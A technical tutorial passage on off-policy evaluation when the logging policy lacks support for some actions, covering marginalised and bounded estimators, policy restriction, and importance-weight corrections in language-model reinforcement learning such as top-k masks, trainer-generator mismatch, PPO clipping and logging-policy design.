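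Saito and Joachims proposed an estimator in 2022, called marginalised IPS (MIPS), that uses such features without a reward model. It weights each record by how often the two policies choose a feature e, instead of how often they choose the action:

V̂_MIPS(π) = (1/n) Σ_i r_i · p(e_i|x_i,π) / p(e_i|x_i,π0).

The support condition is weaker because the logging policy has to cover every feature the target policy uses, but not every action. Suppose A is a politics article and B and C are sports articles. If the site never shows C, politics gets a weight of 0.20/0.90 = 0.22 and sports gets 0.80/0.10 = 8. The estimate tends to 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.18, which in effect assigns B's click rate to C. The expected average weight is still 1, so checking the average weight does not reveal that C is missing.

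MIPS is unbiased if the features capture everything about an action that affects the reward. Chandak, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, give the bias when they do not:

E [ Σ_{a<b} π0(a|x,e) π0(b|x,e) · (q(x,a) − q(x,b)) · (w(x,b) − w(x,a)) ],

where π0(a|x,e) is the probability that a logged record with feature e came from action a. With C shown to 1% of visitors, nine in ten sports records are about B. The sum for sports is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.20 − 0.40) × (50 − 3.33) = −0.84, and a tenth of the records are about sports, so the bias is −0.084. In return, the variance per record falls from 10.13 to 1.37. Finer features reduce the bias but bring back the variance and the need for support, and if every article has its own category, MIPS is the same as IPS.

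Chandak and colleagues learn the features from the log by balancing a bound on the bias against a bound on the variance. Their features depend on the context as well as the action, because the same dose of adrenaline can save one patient and kill another. The method had a lower error than earlier versions of MIPS on simulated data and on a fashion retailer's log. But its variance bound assumes ordinary positivity, so these results support using it for actions that are rare in the log more than for actions that are missing from it.

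Taufiq and colleagues go further and weight each record by the average importance weight of all logged records with the same outcome. They prove that this reduces the variance if the weights are exact, and the method had the lowest error on all seven of their classification data sets. It still assumes ordinary positivity and cannot recover the clicks of an article that the site never shows. If the site never shows C, the records with clicks have an average weight of 0.73. Multiplying that by the overall click rate of 0.11 gives an estimate of 0.08, the same as IPS.

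### Combinations, other sites and decision boundaries

A new action may be a new combination of familiar parts. Kishimoto and colleagues use the example of video thumbnails, which vary in the people shown and in the position and size of the title. If each part adds a fixed amount to the click rate, we can use the log to estimate the click rate of an untried combination. Suppose a thumbnail of a man with a small title has a click rate of 0.10, a man with a large title has 0.15, and a woman with a small title has 0.20. A woman with a large title should then have 0.25. This estimate would be wrong if the parts affected each other, for example if the large title covered the woman's face.

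Kishimoto and colleagues relax the additive assumption by allowing some features to interact. For the additive case, they require only that each value of each feature appear in the log. This condition can be too weak. If the site had shown only men with small titles and women with large ones, every value would appear, but no one could separate the effect of the person from that of the title. To train a policy, they combine their estimator with DR, which needs no assumption about how features combine for actions already in the log. The relative weight of the two estimators controls how readily the policy tries new actions.

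Missing rewards may also be available from another hospital, country or group of users. Natsubori and colleagues group similar domains and apply DR to their combined logs. Each action that the target policy takes then needs to appear in the logs of only one domain in the group. The remaining bias depends on whether the reward model captures the differences between domains. For example, suppose a sister site has the same click rates for A and B but a rate of 0.35 for C. If the model predicts no difference between the sites, the estimate is 0.08 + 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.255, which is much closer to 0.28 than the estimates based on the reward model or on categories.

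Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, deal with logging policies that have no randomness. Suppose a shop sends a coupon to every customer with a predicted response above 0.5. Customers at 0.49 and 0.51 are almost alike, but only one of them gets the coupon, so comparing customers near the boundary shows the coupon's effect there. To evaluate a policy that changes decisions further from the boundary, they assume that the difference in average reward between any two actions is the same in every context.

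If that assumption fails, the estimate still describes customers near the boundary, which may be enough for a policy that moves the boundary only slightly. The researchers applied the method to coupons at Mercari, an online marketplace. They predicted that offering coupons to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost, but they do not report a live test.

### Bounds from the reward range and from smoothness

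An analyst who does not want to rely on one guess can report a range, such as the worst-case range of 0.08 to 0.58 for the news page. Khan and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming that similar users respond similarly to the same action. Formally, the expected reward is Lipschitz,

|q(x,a) − q(x′,a)| ≤ L · d(x,x′),

where d measures the distance between two contexts and L limits how fast the reward can change.

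Suppose visitors have a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The site showed C only to visitors with x up to 0.5, and C's click rate was 0.40 at every x in that range. With L = 0.5, the click rate at x = 0.7 is within 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of the rate at x = 0.5, so it lies between 0.30 and 0.50. At x = 1, it lies between 0.15 and 0.65. The average width of the range over visitors who never saw C is 0.25, a quarter of the worst-case width.

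In general, the method has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model q̂ to the contexts where the logging policy takes the action.
2. For each context x without support, compute q̂(x_j,a) − L · d(x,x_j) for every supported context x_j, and keep the highest value as the lower limit. For the upper limit, add the distance term and keep the lowest value.
3. Multiply the limits by the target policy's probability of taking the action and average them over the log.
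4. Add an ordinary estimate, such as IPS, for the supported part.

The problem in step 2 includes a constraint between every pair of contexts, but Khan and colleagues show that unsupported contexts never tighten each other's limits. By the triangle inequality, a limit that passes through a second unsupported context covers at least as much distance as the direct one. The calculation therefore takes about n² operations, whereas a general solver could need about n⁵. Khan and colleagues also prove that in large samples no method can give narrower limits from the same assumptions.

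One test of the method used an hour of Yahoo! front-page data, in which the site had picked articles at random. The test created a log with missing support by removing records in which users with a low value of one feature saw less promising articles. The logging policy's cutoff on this feature was 0.5. The new policies lowered it, so they would show those articles to some users who never saw them in the log.

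| New cutoff | Records without support | Reduction in width from the worst-case range, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

The smoothness assumption helped least when the new policy differed most from the logged data. The original random data showed each policy's actual value. The reward model alone overestimated these values, while the ranges for the larger values of L always overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the random data.

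L is hard to choose. In a test on 10,000 records from a classification data set, ranges with L = 2 contained the true value only 9.5% of the time. In most samples, the fitted model changed faster than L = 2 allowed, which left the range undefined. We can therefore use a log to detect that L is too small for the contexts it covers, but not to confirm that L is large enough elsewhere. With L = 5, the ranges contained the true value 98.4% of the time, but this assumption is weak because it allows any difference in reward when one feature differs by 0.2.

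These ranges also leave out sampling error. With 1,000 records, even the worst-case ranges contained the true value only 75% of the time. The error in the smooth limits shrinks slowly when users have many features. With five, halving the error takes roughly 128 times as much data.

Smoothness across users gives no information about an article that no user has seen. Khan and colleagues suggest extending the method to features of the actions, and also treating very small propensities as zero, which replaces a noisy estimate with a range. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) does this for treatment effects, using a point estimate for people above a propensity threshold and worst-case limits for those below it. The result is informative if the share of people below the threshold is small relative to the size of the effect among the rest.

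### Changing the question

Another approach is to evaluate or learn a policy that the log covers. The simplest version removes the unsupported actions and rescales the other probabilities. The news policy then shows A to 40% of visitors and B to 60%, and has a value of 0.16. SNIPS gives the same number, but here it is the value of a policy that the site could run.

Incremental interventions, which come from causal inference, start from the logging policy and shift its probabilities towards some actions. For example, the engineers could multiply B's probability by five and rescale, so that 36% of visitors would see B. An action with zero probability stays at zero, so positivity cannot fail. *DOLCE* notes that this policy's value differs from that of the original target policy.

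The same choice arises with continuous actions. For example, a policy that raises every patient's dose would sometimes prescribe doses that nobody has received. "Feasible interventions" replace those doses with nearby ones that have enough data. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) keeps the original policy and uses the nearest supported dose only as the starting point for bounds.

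In learning, a penalty on the KL divergence from the logging policy can have a similar effect, depending on its direction. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) explains that KL(π‖π0) is infinite for any policy that takes an unsupported action, so the learner avoids such actions. The reverse, KL(π0‖π), adds only a finite penalty. For the news policies that penalty is 1.24, so a learner could still move half of its probability to C.

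### The experiments of Sachdeva and colleagues

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies for learning:

- Action restriction removes every unsupported action, as in the news policy worth 0.16.
- Reward extrapolation fills in the missing rewards, either with a model's predictions or with the lowest possible reward. DR belongs here, and so does plain IPS if the lowest reward is zero.
- Policy restriction allows unsupported actions but limits the learned policy's support divergence to at most κ. With κ = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, missing support can bias the value by at most 0.1.

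Policy restriction needs no reward model. In practice, the learner restricts the policy by adding a constant k to every reward before applying IPS, as in BanditNet. The learner can choose k with the MinSup rule, which uses the value of the rarest supported actions as a guess for the value of the missing ones. On the news page without C, the rarest action is B, so MinSup assigns C a click rate of 0.20.

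They tested the methods on two data sets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of photos in ten classes, an action is a guess at the class and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. The logging policy, a briefly trained network, was right 57% of the time. In the second data set, a collection of credit-card transactions, 20 features of each transaction serve as the context and the other eight as the rewards of eight actions. In both, the researchers set every logging probability below 0.01 to zero and varied how many actions this removed.

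Plain IPS got worse as more actions lost support. Action restriction also did poorly and improved the least with more data, probably because it often removed the best action. Filling in rewards with a model generally beat assuming the lowest reward. DR and policy restriction did well on both data sets.

The reward models were good in these tests. When the researchers made them worse by withholding input features, DR and the other methods that used a model lost much of their accuracy, while policy restriction was unaffected. This result is the best evidence for the researchers' recommendation of policy restriction.

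The next table gives the accuracy of policy restriction on CIFAR-10 with k chosen in four ways. The published caption calls the figures error rates, but they must be accuracies, because the oracle, which chooses k using the true labels, has or ties for the highest figure in every row.

| Actions without support | Oracle | Reward model | Lowest reward | MinSup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 88.4 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
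| 60% | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 69% | 86.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| 77% | 85.3 | 85.3 | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| 81% | 85.2 | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.7 |

The learned policy was right far more often than the logging policy, even with 81% of actions missing. The average reward with MinSup on the credit-card data fell only from 0.793 with full support to 0.759 with 80% of actions missing.

Policy restriction can do this because a network generalises. If the logging policy never chose "cat" for one photo of a cat but did for others, the network can learn the label from those others. It cannot learn a label that never appears in the log, and Kishimoto and colleagues point out that such methods cannot handle completely new actions.

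Action restriction also requires more computation than policy restriction, which needs only the logged propensities. With action restriction, the system must compute the logging policy's probabilities for every new context, and after several rounds of learning it must do so for every past policy.

### What an analyst can claim

For the news page without C, the approaches support different statements, assuming a log long enough to ignore sampling error.

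| Approach | Claim | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| DR or a hybrid | The target policy is worth 0.205 | C's click rate is 0.25, as the model predicts |
| Weights on categories | The target policy is worth 0.18 | C's click rate equals B's |
| Reward range | The target policy is worth between 0.08 and 0.58 | None beyond the range of the rewards |
| Action restriction | Showing A to 40% of visitors and B to 60% is worth 0.16 | None |

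An analyst can also calculate how high C's click rate must be for the target policy to be the better choice. The target policy's value is 0.08 plus half of C's click rate, and the logging policy's value is 0.11, so the target policy is better if C's click rate is above 6%. It also beats always showing B if C's click rate is above 24%. Editors who have never tested C may still be confident that its click rate is above 6%, since even A, the weakest article in the log, has a click rate of 10%.

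## Decisions in sequence and the training of language models

In the examples so far, the system makes one decision and then receives a reward. Many other systems make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. For example, a doctor adjusts a patient's dose every week, and a language model writes thousands of words before anyone checks its answer. Evaluating a new policy for such a system requires positivity at every step, and the importance weight becomes a product with one factor per step.

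### Products of weights

Suppose each record follows one patient for many weeks. At step t, the doctor sees the patient's state s_t, takes an action a_t, and observes a reward r_t and the next state. The probability of the record under the logging policy is

p(s_1) · Π_t π0(a_t|s_t) · p(r_t, s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t).

The target policy changes only the factors π0(a_t|s_t). Everything about how patients respond cancels from the ratio of the two probabilities, which leaves the weight

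W = Π_t w_t, with w_t = π(a_t|s_t) / π0(a_t|s_t).

IPS multiplies the record's total reward by W, and the earlier proof applies with whole records in place of single actions. Positivity now requires the logging policy to have some chance of taking every action the target policy might take in every state the target policy might reach. Small gaps accumulate over a sequence. If 1% of the target policy's probability falls on unsupported actions at each step, the sequences that could appear in the log account for only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its probability over 100 steps.

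The spread of the weights also grows with each step. If the steps are independent, the mean of W² is the product of the mean squared weights at each step. For example, the mean squared weight at a single step is about 1.1 when the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target policy chooses one of them 66% of the time.

| Steps | Mean squared weight | Effective size of a log with a million records |
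|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 909,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 386,000 |
| 50 | 117 | 8,500 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 73 |

If a difference between the logging and target policies reduces the effective sample size by 9% in a single decision, the same difference repeated over 100 decisions leaves almost nothing. A low average importance weight may then mean that some actions are missing from the logging policy or only that there are too few records, as in a short log of single decisions.

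Per-decision weights reduce the variance when rewards arrive before the end of the sequence. The reward at step t cannot depend on later actions, so an analyst can multiply it by w_1 · … · w_t and leave out the later factors. The estimate stays unbiased because, under positivity, each later factor averages 1 whatever happened before. A reward at step 10 then has a mean squared weight of 2.6 instead of 13,781. If each step's reward counts 10% less than the one before, the variance stays bounded however long the sequence is, because the squared discount shrinks faster than the mean squared weight grows (0.9² × 1.1 is below 1). Per-decision weights do not help if the only reward comes at the end.

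### Weights on visited states

A product of weights depends on the whole path to a state, but in a Markov decision process the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An analyst can therefore weight each step by two factors, ω(s) · w, however long the sequence is. Here ω(s) is the share of time the target policy would spend in state s, divided by the share the logging policy spends there.

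The state ratio ω(s) can still be unbounded. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, give the example of a queue. Suppose customers arrive at half the rate the server can handle, so at least s customers are present for a fraction 0.5^s of the time. If the target policy raises arrivals to 60% of capacity, the state ratio is 0.8 × 1.2^s, which is about 5 with ten customers present and 190 with thirty. The ratio grows without limit even though both policies can reach every queue length.

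Mehrabi and Wager measure the tail of the ratio with a number δ. Under the logging policy, the probability that ω(s) exceeds x falls at least as fast as x^−(1+δ), so 1 + δ plays the same role as Ma and Wang's tail index γ. Their estimator uses one long record of T steps and caps the state ratio at a level τ_t that rises over time:

V̂ = Σ_t c_t w_t (r_t + v̂(s_{t+1}) − q̂(s_t,a_t)) / Σ_t c_t w_t, with c_t = min(ω̂(s_t), τ_t).

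Here q̂ estimates how far the future rewards after an action exceed the policy's long-run average, and v̂ is the average of q̂ over the target policy's actions. If q̂ is exactly right, the bracket averages the policy's value in every state, and the cap causes no bias. Mehrabi and Wager prove the following rates:

| Tail of the state ratio | Cap at step t | Mean squared error shrinks like |
|---|---|---|
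| δ above 1 | √t or higher | 1/T |
| δ = 1 | √t | (log T)/T |
| δ below 1 | t^(1/(1+δ)) | T^(−2δ/(1+δ)) |

Estimating q and ω adds another term to the error, the product of the mean squared errors of q̂ and ω̂. When δ is above 1, the estimate is approximately normal in long records and has the lowest variance that theory allows, provided the cap grows at a suitable rate and q̂ and ω̂ are accurate enough. In the queue, δ is about 2.8 if arrivals rise to 60% of capacity, but only 0.71 if they rise to 75%, and halving the typical error then takes about 5.3 times as much data instead of four times.

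The tail is also related to how quickly the effect of past states fades. Suppose the action weight w never exceeds e^ζ, and the difference between any two starting distributions is multiplied by at most e^(−1/t0) at each step. Mehrabi and Wager prove that δ is then at least 1/(ζ t0). With action weights up to 1.5 and t0 = 5, δ is at least about 0.49, and at that value halving the error takes about eight times as much data. They cite a lower bound by Hu and Wager to show that, when ζ t0 is above 1, no estimator can achieve a faster rate on every problem of this kind.

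The theorems still require bounded action weights, so they do not help with actions the logging policy never takes. State weights also give no advantage for ordinary text generation, where the state is all the text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the state weight is the same product of earlier action weights that the method was meant to avoid.

### Tokens as actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The reward often comes only at the end, for example when a program checks the answer to a maths problem. The system that generates the text is the logging policy, and the model being trained is the target policy. They can differ because the generating system runs an older version of the model, leaves out unlikely tokens, or uses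 different software.

Training changes the model in the direction

Σ_t w_t · A · ∇log π(a_t|s_t),

where ∇log π(a_t|s_t) is the change in the model's parameters that makes the token more likely. A is the advantage, which is usually the response's reward minus the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the response's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

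An exact correction would use the product of the weights over the whole response. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* that in a response of 10,000 tokens, this product can reach e^100 even if every weight is within about 1% of 1. Training programs therefore often use w_t alone. This corrects the choice of the next token, but the preceding text still comes from the generator's distribution, so the update is generally biased. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) bounds the remaining discrepancy.

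Bai and colleagues prove that this bias need not change the final policy. They penalise the model for moving away from a fixed reference model, and each token's penalty includes its own divergence and that of all later tokens. The average update is then zero only at the policy that maximises the penalised reward, even if older models generated the text. The proof requires the generating models to give nonzero probability to every token the trained model might choose, and common sampling settings violate this condition.

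### Sampling that leaves tokens out

Text generators often exclude unlikely tokens, which tend to spoil the text. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The trained model is a softmax policy, so it still gives every token some probability.

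| Next token | Model's probability | Generator's probability, top-k with k = 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| a | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| this | 0.10 | 0 | undefined |
| our | 0.05 | 0 | undefined |

*Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the weights are equal. If the model and the generator otherwise agree, every kept token's weight is the model's total probability on the kept tokens. This total can't exceed 1, so the missing 15% of the model's probability shows up only in the average weight, which is 0.85.

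*When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) shows that, for a given preceding text, weighting each token recovers exactly the contribution of the tokens the generator kept and nothing from those it dropped. The missing share is much larger for whole responses. If the generator drops 1% of the model's probability at each of 1,000 tokens, the responses it can write make up only 0.004% of the model's probability. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) used a generator with k = 20 and p = 0.95, and acknowledges that the resulting responses cannot give an exact importance-sampling estimate for the unrestricted model. The effective sample sizes TETPO uses to tune training are therefore approximate.

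One remedy is to keep the sampling mask, a record of the tokens the generator allowed at each position. During training, the program sets the score of every excluded token to minus infinity before applying the softmax. In the table, the model's probability of "the" becomes 0.71, and the token's weight becomes 1. *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives the formula and cites the training of the model MAI-Thinking-1 as an example.

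The mask restores positivity by changing the target policy, like the action restriction that Sachdeva and colleagues tested. The model learns to choose among the tokens the generator allowed, but not whether the excluded token "this" would have been better. The results apply to a model that samples with the mask, and running the model without it gives a different policy.

The alternative is to generate from the full vocabulary. *Stale but Stable* did this in its experiments by setting the temperature and p to 1 and turning off the limit k. It reports no comparison with the mask. Even without truncation, the KL divergence between the training and generating probabilities was about 0.001, so the two policies were not identical.

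### One model, two programs

Most large training systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the two programs can compute very different probabilities from the same model. In tests with Qwen2.5-32B, some tokens had a probability of 1 in the generating program and 0 in the training program. The generating program also did not directly return the probabilities it had used for sampling, so the researchers modified it to record these propensities.

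The disagreement comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Fast programs use different orders and less precise numbers. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference there can change which ones the model uses.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a mixture-of-experts model. They compared next-token probabilities at the start of the response to 500 questions, using a 32-bit program as the trainer. They also derived a bound on the gradient bias that remains when the program clips each weight to the range from 1 − c to 1 + c:

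1. Clipping changes the total weight on a token from π(a|s) to π0(a|s) · clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c).
2. The two differ by the part of |π(a|s) − π0(a|s)| that exceeds c · π0(a|s).
3. If no advantage is larger than A_max and no ∇log π is longer than G, the length of the bias is at most

A_max · G · E_s [ Σ_a max( |π(a|s) − π0(a|s)| − c · π0(a|s), 0 ) ].

With c = 0, every weight is 1 and the bound applies to training without any correction. The bound falls as c increases and reaches zero once the range includes every weight. Wu and Xu assume positivity, but the algebra also holds when the generator excludes a token, so that π0(a|s) = 0. That token's term stays at π(a|s) for every c.

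The table gives the size of the bias relative to the gradient. FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit number formats, but BF16's rounding errors are about eight times as large as FP16's.

| Generator | Weights off by more than 5% | Weights off by more than 20% | Bias, no correction | Bias, c = 0.1 | Bias, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM in FP16 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| vLLM in BF16 | 11.5% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
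| Model weights rounded to 8 bits | 34.7% | 10.7% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% |

The bound was 9 to 11 times the measured bias, so it is safe but loose. The measurements cover only the first token of each response and use artificial advantages, so they do not show how errors build up over a long response.

Truncated importance sampling uses the weight min(w, C), the same cap that reduces variance in a single-step estimate. According to *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, it stabilises training even when the generator rounds its numbers aggressively. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with other corrections on three mixture-of-experts models. They trained each model on school maths problems, three times per method, and averaged its accuracy on five maths tests:

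| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact weight | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| FP16 in both programs | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Fixed cap | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Discard tokens with weights outside a fixed range | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Cap that depends on the token's probability | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

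The last row is Yu and colleagues' own method. A given disagreement between the training program and the generator changes the weight of an unlikely token more than that of a likely one. If a token's odds are twice as high in the training program as in the generator, its weight is about 1.01 when its training probability is 0.99 but 1.9 when that probability is 0.10. A fixed cap therefore mainly affects unlikely tokens. Yu and colleagues instead cap the weight at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the token's probability in the training program. This allows a weight of 3.07 at p = 0.1 but only 1.23 at p = 0.9.

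On the first model, a fixed cap of 2 gained only 0.4 points over no correction, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. A cap of 1.13 lowered accuracy to 8.9%, far below the untrained model, although it changed about as many tokens as the new method (4.3% against 3.8%). This suggests that which tokens a cap changes can matter more than how many. The new method beat discarding by less than one point on every model, which is weak evidence with three runs each.

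Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself or reject bad data. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes replaying the generator's choice of sub-networks during training. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes discarding a whole response if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a limit. Computing the divergence over the full vocabulary can reveal a disagreement even where the sampled token has a weight near 1. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) presents a system in which the two programs agree exactly. Comparisons with this system showed that the mismatch alone can destabilise training, and that carefully combined corrections come close to the system's performance.

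### PPO stops updates

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, also clips ratios, but for a different purpose. Its ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model before the latest round of updates. For each token, PPO maximises

min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

with ε often set to 0.2. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) works out the gradient case by case. When the clipped term is the smaller one, it is constant, so the token has no effect on the update. The table gives the factor that multiplies A · ∇log π:

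| Ratio | Advantage | No clipping | Weight capped at 1.2 | PPO, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | positive | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1.3 | negative | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | positive | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | negative | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

PPO stops an update once the token's probability has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours, whereas a cap on the importance weight limits the size of the update but keeps its direction. PPO also leaves a large weight uncapped when the advantage is negative, so it does not limit the variance as a cap does.

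It follows that PPO's average gradient differs from the unclipped one by

− E [ 1(update stopped) · ρ · A · ∇log π(a|s) ],

where the indicator equals 1 for the tokens PPO stops. For the token in the first row, the cap removes 0.1 and PPO removes 1.3. Wu and Xu say that their reasoning also applies to PPO, but their formula counts only the part of a weight beyond the limit, so it can understate PPO's bias. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) bounds the bias for a simpler rule that stops every token whose ratio is out of range, whatever the sign of its advantage. The bias is at most a constant times the average total variation distance between the old and new policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Small updates therefore keep the bias small.

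Bai and colleagues show how PPO's clipping rule can turn noise into bias. Suppose a token's ratio is already above 1 + ε and its true advantage is zero, but the estimated advantage is σ or −σ with equal probability. Without clipping, these errors cancel on average. PPO drops the positive errors and keeps the negative ones, so the average advantage it uses is −σ/2.

If the program computes PPO's ratios by dividing by the generator's probabilities, a mismatch between generator and trainer can push ratios outside the clipping range before training starts. With 8-bit weights, Wu and Xu found that about one token in ten had a ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 at the first step. Top-k sampling can have a similar effect: if the kept tokens hold 75% of the model's probability, every ratio at that position starts at 0.75, and PPO ignores any token there with a negative advantage.

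The upper limit mostly affects unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability cannot exceed 1, but a token with probability 0.001 reaches it at 0.0012. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) identified PPO's clipping as the main cause of poor learning in its experiments, because some tokens dropped out after the first update and could not contribute to later ones. Its replacement, CISPO, multiplies the gradient by a capped weight:

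min(w, 1 + ε) · A · ∇log π(a|s).

When the news site's engineers capped the weight inside the objective and then took the gradient, clicks on C had no effect on training. CISPO treats the capped weight as a constant when taking the gradient, so a click on C would still raise C's probability, with a weight of 10 instead of 50. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) still uses CISPO, with an upper cap and no positive lower limit. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses the same update for its version of truncated importance sampling.

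The evidence on whether capping works better than PPO's rule is mixed. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms. Bai and colleagues found the opposite in a harder setting. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on maths problems, updating the generator only once every 64 training steps and running it at lower precision than the trainer. CISPO's training accuracy rose and then fell sharply on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and it also collapsed on the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. A version of PPO's rule avoided these collapses but learned more slowly than the researchers' own method, taking about 640 updates instead of 200 to reach 50% accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter model. CISPO probably collapsed because a cap limits the effect of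 any one token but does not stop many small updates from moving the model away from the policy that generated the data.

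## Choosing logging probabilities before the data are collected

Engineers who can still choose the logging probabilities can prevent much of the problem that clipping, reward models and sampling masks address after the data are collected. Suppose the news site shows C to 5% of visitors instead of 1%, and A to 86% instead of 90%. C's weight falls from 50 to 10, and the variance of IPS falls from 10.13 to 2.13 per record. With 1,000 visits, the typical error falls from 0.101 to 0.046. IPS stays unbiased, whereas capping C's weight at 10 reduced the variance but introduced a bias of −0.16.

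### Minimum probabilities and mixtures

Epsilon-greedy choice is a simple way to secure positivity. The system picks uniformly at random among all K actions in a share ε of decisions, and takes the action it rates best in the rest. Every action then has a propensity of at least ε/K. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that chose articles for the MSN homepage this way, with ε = 33%. If there are 30 articles, each has a probability of at least 1.1%, and no importance weight can exceed 91.

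Softmax choice also gives every action a positive probability, but it sets no useful minimum. An action that scores 15 points below the best one has a probability of less than one in three million.

Engineers can add a minimum to any production policy by mixing it with a wider one:

π0(a|x) = (1 − ε) π_prod(a|x) + ε π_wide(a|x).

Since π0 is never below ε π_wide, the weight w = π/π0 is at most π/(ε π_wide). If the wider policy π_wide is uniform, this bound is at most K/ε, which grows with the number of actions K. If the wider policy is the target policy π itself, the bound is 1/ε for any number of actions. In that second case, with rewards between 0 and 1, the average of w²r² is at most 1/ε times the average of w r, which is V(π), so the variance per record is at most V(π)/ε − V(π)².

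Specialists in simulation call this defensive importance sampling, which *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) credits to Owen and Zhou (2000). *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) notes that the guarantee is only relative to sampling from the target. A well-chosen alternative could have much lower variance than the mixture.

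On the news page, small changes to the production policy have very different effects:

| Logging policy | A | B | C | Weight of C | Variance per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production policy | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 50 | 10.13 |
| 5% uniform | 0.872 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 19 | 3.92 |
| 5% target policy | 0.865 | 0.101 | 0.035 | 14 | 3.00 |
| Four points moved from A to C | 0.860 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 10 | 2.13 |
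| 5% taken from every action and given to C | 0.855 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 8 | 1.82 |

The last row follows a method from *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021). The method chooses the logging policy with the largest minimum propensity among those that earn at least a fraction α of the production policy's reward, whatever the rewards turn out to be. Since a single action might earn all the reward, every action has to keep at least α times its production probability.

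Mixing in a uniform policy is usually wasteful under this rule, because it returns some of the freed probability to actions that are already common. Zhu and Kveton instead multiply every production probability by α and use the rest to raise the rarest action until it matches the next rarest, then raise both together, and so on. They call this water-filling. In their example, where the production probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and α is 0.8, the best uniform mixture gives the rarest action 0.205, while water-filling gives it 0.26. The method doesn't use the target policy, so it suits logs for learning a policy or for evaluating many policies that engineers haven't yet designed.

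### What the designer knows

Engineers who know something about the target policy or the rewards can do better than a general minimum probability. Douglas and colleagues find the logging policy that gives IPS the lowest mean squared error for clicks, provided that positivity holds. When the target policy or the rewards are unknown, they minimise the worst-case error.

| What the designer knows | Best logging probabilities | On the news page (A, B, C) | Variance for the target policy |
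|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.288 |
| Only the rewards | q/(c + q²) | 0.16, 0.31, 0.53 | 0.194 |
| Only the target policy | π | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.202 |
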